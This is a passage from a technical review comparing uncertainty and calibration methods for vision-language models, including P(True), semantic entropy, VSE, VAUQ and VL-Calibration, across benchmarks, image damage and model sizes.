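The second explanation can't be complete, because P(True) scored 0.77 on ScienceQA, its best result on any benchmark, even though the answer there is only an option number. The listed options may help by letting the model compare its answer with the alternatives.

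### Why P(True) scored 0.27 in another study

Wang and colleagues report AUROCs for P(True) on Qwen2.5-VL-7B of 0.27 on poor images, 0.26 on vague questions and 0.43 on questions the image alone can't settle. Seifi and colleagues got 0.70 on the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B, so the low scores are probably not because these models are unable to judge answers.

Much of the difference comes from the target, since Wang and colleagues wanted the score to separate unclear inputs from clear ones. An AUROC of 0.27 means P(True) separated the two groups fairly well but in the wrong direction, because reversing the score would give 0.73.

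Correct refusals would produce this pattern, because P(True) can reasonably rate them as true. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused to answer 27% of the questions with poor images and 2% of those with clear ones. If P(True) rated every refusal as more certain than every other answer and ranked the other answers at random, the AUROC would be about 0.38. Refusals could therefore explain roughly half of the drop from 0.5 to 0.27.

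The prompt probably contributed too, since a model that sees less of the exchange has less to judge. Wang and colleagues label their P(True) prompt for this model "question-only", whereas Seifi and colleagues' prompt included both the question and the proposed answer.

The model also matters, but less. Removing Qwen2.5-VL-7B raises P(True)'s average over Wang and colleagues' open models from 0.45 to about 0.48, so the method was close to guessing on the others, and the strongly reversed scores are specific to this model or its prompt. Across Seifi and colleagues' twelve models, P(True) ranged from 0.61 to 0.77, which is a wide range but much smaller than the gap between the two studies.

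In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested how well P(True) detects wrong answers, as Seifi and colleagues did, using five open VLMs with 4.5 to 27 billion active parameters. The probe they trained had an average AUROC of 0.79 and beat P(True) on every model. The two strongest of the seven existing methods were also probes. P(True) was a useful baseline but was not competitive with the best trained methods.

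The mix of questions probably put P(True) at a disadvantage. About 71% of the 30,514 test questions came from GQA and POPE, which mostly call for one-word or yes-or-no answers. The probes also had an advantage over P(True) because they learned from 20,000 labelled answers to GQA questions.

### What abstention catches

Whether a model answers "unknown" when allowed to is a weak uncertainty score by itself, with an average AUROC of 0.60. But the models rarely gave that response to questions they could answer. For a score with two values, the AUROC is 0.5 + (*w* − *c*)/2, where *w* is the share of wrong answers that the score flags and *c* is the share of correct answers that it flags. This formula, combined with the overall abstention rate and accuracy that Seifi and colleagues report, gives a rough estimate of both shares.

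| Benchmark | AUROC | "Unknown" replies | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 0.63 | 4.8% | 27% | 1% |
| MMMU | 0.55 | 6.2% | 11% | 1% |
| MM-Vet | 0.66 | 16.8% | 35% | 3% |
| FSVQA (sentences) | 0.67 | 13.3% | 37% | 3% |
| MM-Vet with long answers | 0.53 | 3.3% | 7% | 1% |
| LLaVA-Bench (long) | 0.56 | 5.6% | 12% | Under 1% |

When a model abstained, its ordinary answer was usually wrong, but models did not abstain on most of the questions they got wrong. Asking for detailed answers on MM-Vet nearly stopped the models from abstaining. Multiple-choice options also reduced abstention, though by less. When Seifi and colleagues removed the options from ScienceQA and MMMU, the AUROC of abstention rose from 0.59 to 0.65.

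Abstention caught some errors that had unremarkable scores on the other measures. Seifi and colleagues show twelve such errors on FSVQA, one for each model. These errors had token-probability and sampling scores anywhere between the 5th and 90th percentiles, so no single threshold would have caught them all. This is why the abstention check improved their router's AUROC.

The examples also suggest that abstention may be better at finding questions without a clear answer than at finding objects the model has misread. They include questions about whether a cat is mad, whether a man with a bike is tired and whether there is enough bread for two people, none of which a picture may settle. A model can give a fluent guess every time it has to answer such a question, yet choose "unknown" when the prompt allows it.

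One of the twelve looks more like a formatting error. The model's output stated that the bed had a white comforter and no yellow one, which answers the question, but then gave the answer as "unknown".

### Written reasoning and overconfidence

Many VLMs now write out their reasoning before they answer, which could reveal or hide their uncertainty. Welch and colleagues tested this on the open models Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each model answered the same questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. Three of the four benchmarks involve knowledge or reasoning, and the fourth, Oxford Pets, asks only for the breed of a cat or dog.

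The researchers compared several scores. One was the probability of the final answer, leaving out the reasoning tokens. Another, a self-report close to P(True), was the probability that the model would say "yes" when asked whether it was confident in its answer. A third was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the majority.

The table shows the prediction rejection ratio, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. Each cell gives two averages over the four models, the first without reasoning and the second with it.

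| Benchmark | Accuracy | Answer probability | Self-report | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 72% → 75% | 0.62 → 0.13 | 0.65 → 0.41 | 0.46 → 0.30 |
| OK-VQA | 52% → 46% | 0.52 → 0.35 | 0.38 → 0.37 | 0.34 → 0.44 |
| MMMU-Pro | 32% → 38% | 0.38 → 0.11 | 0.28 → 0.26 | 0.12 → 0.29 |
| MathVista | 58% → 64% | 0.53 → 0.23 | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.35 → 0.58 |

Reasoning made answer probability worse at ranking errors in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, even where accuracy rose. Agreement improved in 12 and declined in the other four, all on Oxford Pets. Self-report improved in six and declined in ten, mostly by small amounts.

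Welch and colleagues attribute the damage to the reasoning, which makes answer probability less reliable because it has usually stated the conclusion before the model writes its final answer. The answer tokens are then easy to predict from the preceding text, whether or not the conclusion is right. In one example, a model concluded that a length was 3 inches when the correct answer was 2, and the probability of "3" rose as the reasoning went on.

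They tested this explanation on 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B had mentioned its answer while reasoning. They masked every mention and recomputed the answer's probability, keeping the answer itself the same. The rejection ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 that the model reached without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

On short factual questions, this is strong evidence for the explanation. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so the length of the reasoning doesn't account for the overconfidence.

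These results seem to contradict Xuan and colleagues' finding that reasoning models were better calibrated. But they measured the confidence models wrote down, not the probability of the answer, and they compared different models instead of turning reasoning on and off in one model.

Xuan and colleagues' closest comparison, between the two versions of Kimi-VL, shows little benefit from reasoning in text. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning version's ECE was 0.059 lower, but its accuracy was also 6.5 points higher. On Visual SimpleQA, it was more accurate but had a higher ECE (0.476 against 0.421). The large improvement appears only in o3 and o4-mini. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to reasoning with images, but OpenAI has not published how it trained these models, so other parts of the training could be responsible.

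Welch and colleagues' ECE results for self-report fit with this. On MMMU-Pro and MathVista, reasoning lowered ECE for all four models, from an average of 0.40 to 0.31, a drop larger than the gain in accuracy. On OK-VQA, where reasoning made the models less accurate, it raised ECE for all four, from 0.34 to 0.43.

Answer probability and self-report may work less well on models trained to reason. Welch and colleagues also compared the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B with its "Thinking" version. On MathVista, accuracy rose from 64% to 80% with the Thinking version, but the rejection ratio for answer probability fell from 0.43 to 0.01. The ratio for self-report fell on all four benchmarks. On MathVista it fell from 0.47 to 0.29, while the ratio for agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.77. Agreement between complete attempts is the safer choice for a model that reasons at length, although ten attempts take much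 more computation when each includes long reasoning.

### Training separate visual and reasoning confidence

A single confidence figure can't show whether the model doubts its reading of the image or its reasoning. Xuan and colleagues tried to separate the two with prompts alone. The model first described the image and stated its confidence in the description, then took that assessment into account when answering the question. On the IsoBench images, this lowered ECE for Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 0.431 to 0.365. About half of that reduction matches a rise in accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%.

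Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to make this separation. The model describes the image, states a visual confidence *v*, reasons, states a reasoning confidence *r*, and then answers. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean:

2*vr*/(*v* + *r*)

The combined score stays close to the lower of the two confidences. If visual confidence is 0.2 and reasoning confidence is 0.9, the combined score is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55.

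The training uses reinforcement learning on 12,000 visual reasoning questions. The model earns a reward for a correct answer and loses some of it when its overall confidence is far from 1 on a correct answer or far from 0 on a wrong one. Visual confidence needs a target of its own, but the training data has no labels for whether a description is accurate. Xiao and colleagues therefore calculate a substitute from the model's token probabilities:

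visual certainty = log *D* − log *H*

*D* measures how much the token probabilities in the description change when 80% of the image is masked, and *H* is the average token entropy of the description. Certainty is high when the description depends strongly on the image and the model had few plausible alternatives. The method rescales certainty to between 0 and 1, and the model loses reward if its visual confidence is far from the rescaled value.

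The table gives averages over thirteen benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. It compares the original model's stated confidence with the strongest of the other methods that Xiao and colleagues ran. Several of those methods also train stated confidence.

| | Original model | Strongest other method | VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, accuracy | 51.6% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
| 4B, AUROC | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
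| 4B, ECE | 0.421 | 0.167 | 0.098 |
| 8B, accuracy | 61.0% | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| 8B, AUROC | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 8B, ECE | 0.401 | 0.171 | 0.071 |

VL-Calibration is best compared with the strongest other method, because several kinds of training improve both accuracy and calibration. Against that method on the 8B model, it lowered ECE by 0.100 but raised accuracy by only 3.0 points, so most of the improvement is in the confidence itself. The AUROC gain of 0.09 supports this, since lowering average confidence alone could not have produced it. The original models' stated confidence was barely better than guessing, but these results show that training can improve it.

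The gains were uneven. On MMMU-Pro, the 4B model still had an ECE of 0.335, barely below the 0.340 of the strongest other method. Most of the thirteen benchmarks involve mathematics or diagrams, so the averages are weaker evidence about photographs. The method also requires retraining the model, so it can't be used by anyone who can only reach a closed model through its interface.

The visual target can also reward high visual confidence in a misreading. If a model mistakes a moth for a butterfly, its description may still depend heavily on the image and have low entropy, which gives it a high visual certainty. Only the separate penalty for being confident in a wrong answer then discourages that confidence.

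## Uncertainty scores when the image causes the error

The main comparison studies did not sort wrong answers by cause, so their AUROCs don't measure how well a method detects perceptual errors. Other experiments test this more directly. Some use photographs that are hard to make out, some damage clear images and count the new errors, and some use pictures that contradict what the question suggests.

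### Poor photographs, vague questions and mismatches

Wang and colleagues built their main test from VizWiz, where five crowd workers had marked why people might disagree about the answer to each question about a photograph. In the poor-image set, at least four of the five blamed the quality of the photograph, and the question was clear. In the mismatch set, the photograph does not determine the answer. All five workers thought the question was ambiguous for 113 of the 122 items in this set, and that the answer was missing from the picture for the other nine.

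The table gives the AUROC for telling each set from the clear items, averaged over the six open models.

| Method | Poor image | Vague or subjective question | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Sequence probability | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Degree matrix | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
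| P(True) | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The token-probability and sampling scores detected poor photographs almost as well as vague questions, though answer length may have affected these results. The figures are for input-uncertainty detection, so they don't show whether a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

Semantic entropy had its lowest AUROC on mismatches for eight of the nine models, although for two of the Gemini models the next-lowest set was only about 0.01 higher. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even BICR, the probe from *Grounded or Guessing?*, scored 0.54 on mismatches, compared with 0.90 on poor images.

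This may be because a model can settle on one of the objects the question might mean and describe it in every sample. Wang and colleagues tested a clearer kind of ambiguity with CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. They edited questions so that more than one object fitted the description. For example, they deleted "yellow" from a question about the shape of a yellow metal object in a scene that also contained a metal object of a different shape. On Gemma 4 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, sampling scores rose about 28 percentage points more often after such edits than after edits that left only one possible answer. Sampling can therefore detect an ambiguous reference, at least when the possible answers clearly differ.

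### How often damage raises the score

Wang and colleagues also altered clear images and questions and compared each item's uncertainty score before and after. Their uncertainty reflection rate is the share of items whose score went up. Sampling scores vary from run to run, and ties count as no rise, so the rate would not be exactly 0.5 even if the change had no effect. To estimate what the rate would be in that case, they compared two halves of the samples for the same unaltered item and got rates of 0.45 to 0.48.

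The table gives the rate for some of the changes, averaged over three sampling scores (lexical similarity, the degree matrix and a similar agreement score called LUQ).

| Change | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the image | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Blur | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Darker or brighter image | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
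| Question made subjective | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Typing errors in the question | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Question made ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Across these four models, the rate was clearly above the noise level in 117 of 168 tests of image damage, 61 of 120 tests of changes to the question, and 16 of 40 tests of changes to how the two fit together. The last result may reflect the edits more than the scores, because GPT-4o wrote most of the edits and nobody checked that they made the question ambiguous. Harmless edits, such as a slight crop or mild JPEG compression, left the rate within 0.02 of the noise level, so the scores respond to damage rather than to any change in the input.

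### Whether the score rises on the new errors

An uncertainty score that rises on most damaged images does little to help detect errors if it rises just as much on questions the model still gets right. To test this, Wang and colleagues used 462 CLEVR questions about attributes, counts, spatial relations and whether an object was present. A new error is a question that the model answered correctly at first and incorrectly after the image was changed.

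These are probably the clearest examples of perceptual errors in any of the comparisons. The questions need no outside knowledge, and the model had already answered them correctly, so an error after image damage is very likely a misreading of the image. Such errors were also common. Blur caused new errors on 49% of the counting questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The hallucination consistency coefficient (HCC) measures the correlation between the change in a score and the new errors:

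HCC = (*d*₁ − *d*₀)/*s* × √(*n*₁*n*₀/*n*²)

Here *d*₁ is the average change in the score on the *n*₁ new errors, *d*₀ is the average change on the *n*₀ other questions, *s* is the standard deviation of all the changes, and *n* is the total number of questions. Suppose 20 of 100 answers become wrong, and the score rises by an average of 0.5 for those and 0.2 for the rest. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the HCC is 0.3/0.6 × √(20 × 80/100²) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

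Wang and colleagues calculated this for 1,902 settings, each a combination of model, method, question type and change. Eight of the ten changes damaged the image, and the other two were typing errors and shuffled phrases. The link was significantly positive in only 693 settings (36%) and significantly negative in 115. This count makes the scores look somewhat worse than they are, because 597 settings had fewer than ten new errors, which made a significant result unlikely.

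AUROC avoids that problem. The change in the score separated new errors from answers that stayed right with a median AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.69 for the score's level after the damage. The level probably did better because some questions were already hard for the model and had high scores before the damage, and subtracting the earlier score discards that information. The level is also more relevant to a deployed system, which normally has only one version of the image.

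The methods differ much less than one might expect, with one exception.

| Method | Median AUROC, change | Median AUROC, level |
|---|---|---|
| Degree matrix | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Sequence probability | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| P(True) | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The token-probability and sampling methods remained moderately useful for detecting these errors, while P(True) did no better than guessing. Refusals could partly explain P(True)'s poor results on the VizWiz sets, since a model can correctly judge a refusal to be true. That explanation is weaker here, because the target is wrong answers and the analysis leaves out refusals after the change. The model may instead be repeating its misreading of the image when it judges its own answer.

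P(True) is also very sensitive to the prompt. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemma 4 12B to answer with a short phrase, P(True)'s AUROC on poor-quality VizWiz photographs rose from 0.29 to 0.79. A different prompt might have made it work on CLEVR too.

The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash need more caution than the others. About 80% of its apparent new errors were answers that had hit an output limit, and excluding them lowered the AUROC of the change in score from 0.66 to 0.50. The same correction made almost no difference for the other two Gemini models.

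Small misreadings may be harder to detect than errors caused by heavy image damage. *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (2025) tested three token-probability scores on questions that compare two counts. For Qwen-7B and GPT-4o mini, the scores could not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones when the counts differed by one, but began to do so when the difference was four or more. One possible explanation is that a model that miscounts eight objects as seven may assign its answer as much probability as it would if the count were correct.

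### Food photographs in low light

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous measured stated confidence and token probability on the same damaged photographs. Two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, chose the name of a dish from four options. The study used 100 food photographs in 19 conditions: the originals and three strengths each of compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and reduced resolution.

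Most of the damage hardly mattered, but severe low light was disastrous. It cut the brightness to 15% and added random noise.

| | Original | Severe low light |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, accuracy | 99% | 22% |
| SmolVLM, accuracy | 97% | 42% |
| SmolVLM, average token probability | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy was no better than the 25% expected from guessing, but its average stated confidence fell by only 0.029, to 0.87, and its average token probability fell by 0.057. A system that accepted answers with confidence above 0.8 would have accepted most of these guesses.

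The AUROCs in severe low light were also poor, at 0.68 for Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence, 0.62 for its token probability and 0.54 for SmolVLM's token probability. For Qwen2-VL-2B, however, a low AUROC within this condition is a minor problem, because no score could separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones if the model is guessing. The more serious problem is that confidence stayed high on nearly all the dark photographs, when it should have dropped to about 25%.

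The sample size matters even more for the good results. In most conditions other than severe low light, Qwen2-VL-2B's token probability had an AUROC above 0.9, which Ferdous presents as strong error detection. But with 100 photographs and 99% accuracy, the AUROC of 0.92 on the original images depends on a single wrong answer. The AUROC of 0.91 for severe glare is more informative because it includes 13 wrong answers. The near-constant stated confidence may also be partly due to the prompt, which contained a worked example with a confidence of 85.

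Calibrating on clear photographs made the low-light problem worse. Qwen2-VL-2B was slightly underconfident on the clear photographs, with confidence of about 90% and accuracy of 99%. Ferdous corrected this by fitting a temperature that raised confidence. The same temperature increased the ECE on the dark photographs from 0.65 to 0.76. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the photograph reaches the model, which seems sensible because a simple brightness check would have caught this failure and neither confidence score did.

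It is less clear that darkness itself was responsible. In the CLEVR tests by Wang and colleagues, cutting brightness to 20% caused Qwen2.5-VL-7B to make new errors on only 5% of counting questions, compared with 34% for random noise. Ferdous did not test darkness and noise separately.

Larger models from an earlier generation showed a similar pattern. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with noise, blur and JPEG compression added at five strengths. As the damage increased, accuracy fell and stated confidence did not fall as much, so ECE rose. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly identified the tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With moderate noise, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

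This study is small too, with 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks, although Borszukovszki and colleagues checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. Blur and compression raised ECE only slightly on the easy questions and more clearly on the hard ones. GPT-4 Vision had the lowest ECE on the hard questions and refused most often. The ECE calculation leaves out refusals, so part of its advantage may come from skipping questions it would have got wrong.

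Both studies are good evidence that average stated confidence can stay high when an image becomes unreadable. Neither tested a frontier model from 2026, and Borszukovszki and colleagues did not report AUROC, so the results are of little help in judging how well stated confidence detects perceptual errors in current models.

### Confident readings that suppress variety

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that semantic entropy fails when the model's internal representation of the image is overconfident, because every sampled answer then repeats the same interpretation of the image.

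To test this, they needed a measure of the model's confidence about the image, separate from its confidence in its answer. They took the model's final hidden state at each image position in the prompt and converted it into probabilities over words, as the model does when it generates text. Visual entropy is the average entropy of these probabilities across the image positions, and a low value means the model is confident about the image.

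The test images came from ViLP, which pairs each of 300 questions with one picture that fits the usual answer and two that contradict it. Among the questions Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered wrongly on the contradictory pictures, Huy and colleagues compared the 20% with the lowest visual entropy (the visually confident group) to the 20% with the highest (the visually uncertain group). As they had predicted, semantic entropy was low for the confident group and high for the uncertain group. Semantic entropy in the confident group rose when they added slight noise to the images.

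Visual entropy has some independent support as a measure. Wang and colleagues took the same quantity from a method called Dropout Decoding and tested it as an uncertainty score. It detected poor VizWiz photographs with an AUROC of 0.81 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model in the main demonstration, but only 0.64 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.62 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so it may not measure the same thing in every model.

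A bigger weakness is that the experiment used only wrong answers. Noise could raise the entropy of right answers just as much, in which case adding noise would not help detect errors. The full method, called visual semantic entropy (VSE), needs to be judged on its AUROC.

VSE works as follows:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. The method makes ten copies of the image with slight random noise, and the model answers the unchanged question once for each copy.
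3. It groups the ten answers by meaning and picks the most typical answer from each group.
4. The score is the average distance in meaning between the typical answers, weighted by group size.

If six of ten answers are "pouch", the other four are "bag", and the distance between the two is 0.5, the score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.24.

| Benchmark | Model | Semantic entropy | VSE |
|---|---|---|---|
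| A-OKVQA (everyday knowledge) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| A-OKVQA | Gemma 3 4B | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| ViLP | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| ViLP | Gemma 3 4B | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs are Biased (misleading images) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| VLMs are Biased | Gemma 3 4B | 0.700 | 0.776 |

The gains are large in most rows. Most of the improvement on A-OKVQA came from the noise, which raised the AUROC by 0.059 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.043 on Gemma 3 when added to ordinary semantic entropy. On ViLP, however, Gemma 3 gained almost nothing, even though Huy and colleagues based their explanation on its pictures.

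Altering the image is an older idea. *HEDGE* (2025) had already tested VASE and plain semantic entropy under the same protocol. VSE's results are more encouraging than VL-Uncertainty's, a difference Huy and colleagues attribute to VL-Uncertainty's rephrasing of the question. When they combined several rephrasings with several noisy images, the answers grouped more by rephrasing than by image.

This can't fully explain the disagreement with Seifi and colleagues, who got no improvement from blurring the image alone. Huy and colleagues did get an improvement from a light blur on A-OKVQA. The benchmark may matter, and so may the strength of the blur. Huy and colleagues kept the strength constant, while VL-Uncertainty gradually increases it.

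VSE probably detects answers that are fragile in general, not mainly those that rest on a misreading of the relevant object. In a further test on A-OKVQA, Huy and colleagues added noise only inside or only outside the objects mentioned in the question and answer. The AUROC was 0.791 with noise inside and 0.752 with noise outside. Without any noise, the same grouping method scored 0.711 on Qwen2.5-VL. Noise that left the relevant objects untouched therefore produced more than half of the gain from noise over the whole image.

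### Scores that follow the language prior

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *VAUQ*. They argue that the scores fail because the model's certainty comes from the wording of the question. They also used ViLP, which suits this test well because it asks the same question about different pictures. The table gives AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B first, then Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Score | Picture fits the usual answer | Picture contradicts it |
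|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.83 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 0.45 |
| Effect of hiding key parts of the image | 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.63 |
| Both combined (VAUQ) | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.60 |

Token entropy was slightly worse than guessing on pictures that contradict the usual answer. Stated confidence, semantic entropy and a score based on hidden states also became much less useful on LLaVA. This is the clearest evidence that methods from every family can fail when the language prior conflicts with the picture. ViLP's pictures are deliberately unusual, though, so the drop will be smaller on ordinary photographs.

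VAUQ adds a measure of how much the image reduces the model's uncertainty. The model first answers normally. The method then finds the image patches that received the most attention while the model wrote the answer, hides them and recomputes the entropy of the same answer. The score is:

VAUQ = *H* − *α*(*H*ₘ − *H*)

*H* is the entropy with the full image, *H*ₘ is the entropy with the key patches hidden, and *α* weights the image's effect. Suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.3, and *α* is 1. If hiding the patches raises the first answer's entropy to 0.9, its score is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. If the second answer's entropy rises only to 0.35, its score is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. VAUQ treats the second answer as more likely to be wrong because the model was almost as certain without the patches.

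Park and colleagues report that VAUQ had the highest AUROC in 14 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead over semantic entropy was large on ViLP, at 0.77 to 0.64 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. VAUQ was also faster, taking 0.7 seconds per question compared with 7 seconds for semantic entropy.

Two features of the comparison probably exaggerate the gains. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.60 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MM-Vet, whereas Huy and colleagues got 0.72 with the same model and benchmark. Park and colleagues also tuned *α* and the share of patches hidden on the benchmarks themselves. The tuning seems to matter less, since settings chosen on MM-Vet gave 0.72 on CVBench, compared with 0.73 for settings chosen on CVBench itself.

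Wang and colleagues ran VAUQ with its published ViLP settings and compared it with plain entropy on the same answers. They also hid randomly chosen patches to check whether it matters which parts of the image VAUQ hides. The table gives AUROCs for detecting poor VizWiz photographs.

| Model | Plain entropy | Random patches hidden | VAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
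| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

VAUQ's gain over plain entropy was only about 0.02 to 0.03 on two of the models. It was 0.08 on Gemma 4, but hiding random patches produced most of that gain. This test measures input-uncertainty detection, which VAUQ was not designed for, so the small gains don't refute the ViLP results.

The CLEVR errors are a fairer test, and VAUQ did not clearly improve on plain entropy there either. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the median HCC for image damage was 0.18 for VAUQ, 0.16 for plain entropy and 0.19 with random patches hidden. On LLaVA, all three were close to zero. VAUQ's advantage may therefore be limited to questions with a strong language prior, which CLEVR's questions about arrangements of coloured shapes mostly lack.

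### Errors that each method would miss

The two explanations are compatible, but they imply that the methods miss different errors. Suppose a model misreads the number 8 on a sign as a 3. The answer depends on the image, so hiding the sign would raise the entropy sharply. VAUQ would then lower its uncertainty score, as if the answer were well supported. Slight noise might change some of the sampled answers to 8, so VSE has a better chance of catching this error.

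Now suppose the model follows the language prior and calls a green banana yellow. Slight noise won't change an answer that hardly depends on the picture, so all ten samples may still be "yellow" and VSE will stay low. VAUQ should detect this error, because hiding the banana would barely affect the model's certainty. This could also explain why noise helped Gemma 3 so little on ViLP, but not why it helped Qwen2.5-VL more.

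Neither paper compares VSE with VAUQ directly. On ViLP with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VSE scored 0.65 and VAUQ 0.64, but each group generated and marked its own answers, so these scores don't reliably rank the methods. For now, the choice depends mostly on model access and computation. VSE needs only generated text, so it can run on closed models, but it takes ten extra answers per question. VAUQ adds little computation but needs token probabilities and attention weights, which limits it to open models.

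## Model size, accuracy and the vision encoder

Many of the AUROCs reported so far are averages over models of very different sizes. If a method works better on larger models, such an average understates how well it works on them. But larger models are also more accurate, and accuracy alone can change how good an uncertainty score looks.

### P(True) improves with size

Seifi and colleagues tested four models at each of three sizes. The table shows their average results by size for P(True), kernel language entropy (KLE) and token entropy from a second run at temperature 1.0.

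| | 2B | 7–8B | 26–72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52% | 63% | 68% |
| AUROC, P(True) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| AUROC, KLE | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| AUROC, token entropy | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Coverage at 20% risk, P(True) | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Coverage, KLE | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Coverage, token entropy | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

P(True) was the only one of the three methods whose AUROC rose clearly with model size. Among the largest models, it led KLE only because of Qwen3-VL-32B, where it scored 0.75 and KLE scored 0.68. On the other three large models, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. P(True) takes far less computation, so it is preferable even when the two tie.

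The pattern is clearer on long answers. P(True) rose from 0.69 at 2B to 0.76 at 26–72B, while KLE fell from 0.75 to 0.72. P(True) also had higher coverage than KLE with the largest models (0.53 against 0.48). KLE's overall lead on long answers therefore comes from the small and medium models.

Stated confidence did not improve in the same way. The 2B models gave the maximum confidence in 73% of their readable responses, and the two larger groups did so in about 85%. Self-evaluation seems to improve with model size, but the improvement appears in the probabilities of "True" and "False", not in the confidence the models write.

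Newer models of the same size were more accurate, but their errors were not generally easier to detect. Among the 2B and 7–8B models, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL were about 7 points more accurate on average than InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, respectively. The AUROCs of KLE and token entropy fell by 0.01 to 0.02. The AUROC of P(True) rose by 0.03, but nearly all of that gain came from the smallest InternVL model.

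### Why coverage rises when AUROC does not

Token entropy's coverage rose from 0.25 to 0.45 as the models got larger, although its AUROC barely moved. Coverage rose because the larger models were more accurate. Across the twelve models, accuracy has a correlation of about 0.94 with coverage but only about 0.6 with AUROC, when both measures are averaged over the three methods.

A more accurate model has a higher maximum possible coverage, but its actual coverage can rise much faster than that maximum. Suppose a score flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.70 whatever the model's accuracy. If the model gets 50 of 100 questions right, the unflagged answers are 40 right and 20 wrong. A third of them are wrong, so coverage at 20% risk is zero. If the model gets 70 right, the unflagged answers are 56 right and 12 wrong, an error rate of 18%. Coverage therefore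 rises from zero to 68%, while the maximum rises only from 63% to 88%.

Seifi and colleagues conclude that the method matters more for ranking answers and the model matters more for coverage. AUROC ranges from 0.59 to 0.74 across methods but only from 0.67 to 0.75 across models, which supports the claim about ranking. This difference depends on which methods are included, because the range across methods would be little wider than the range across models without the abstention scores, stated-confidence scores and low-temperature token scores.

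### Mixed size effects on medical images

Fazla and colleagues found no size effect that held for every model family. The table compares the smallest and largest models in each of four families, using the best of the eight methods for each model.

| Family | Accuracy | Best AUROC | Lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B to 72B | 42% → 47% | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.17 → 0.20 |
| LLaVA-v1.6, 7B to 34B | 36% → 39% | 0.62 → 0.67 | 0.21 → 0.19 |
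| Molmo, 7B to 72B | 34% → 35% | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.15 → 0.11 |
| MedGemma, 4B to 27B | 37% → 39% | 0.58 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.19 |

Ranking improved with model size in three of the four families and got slightly worse in MedGemma. Calibration improved greatly with size in MedGemma and got a little worse in Qwen2.5-VL. Fazla and colleagues report that it worsened more for Qwen, from 0.125 to 0.197, but they start from the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so their comparison changes both model size and model generation.

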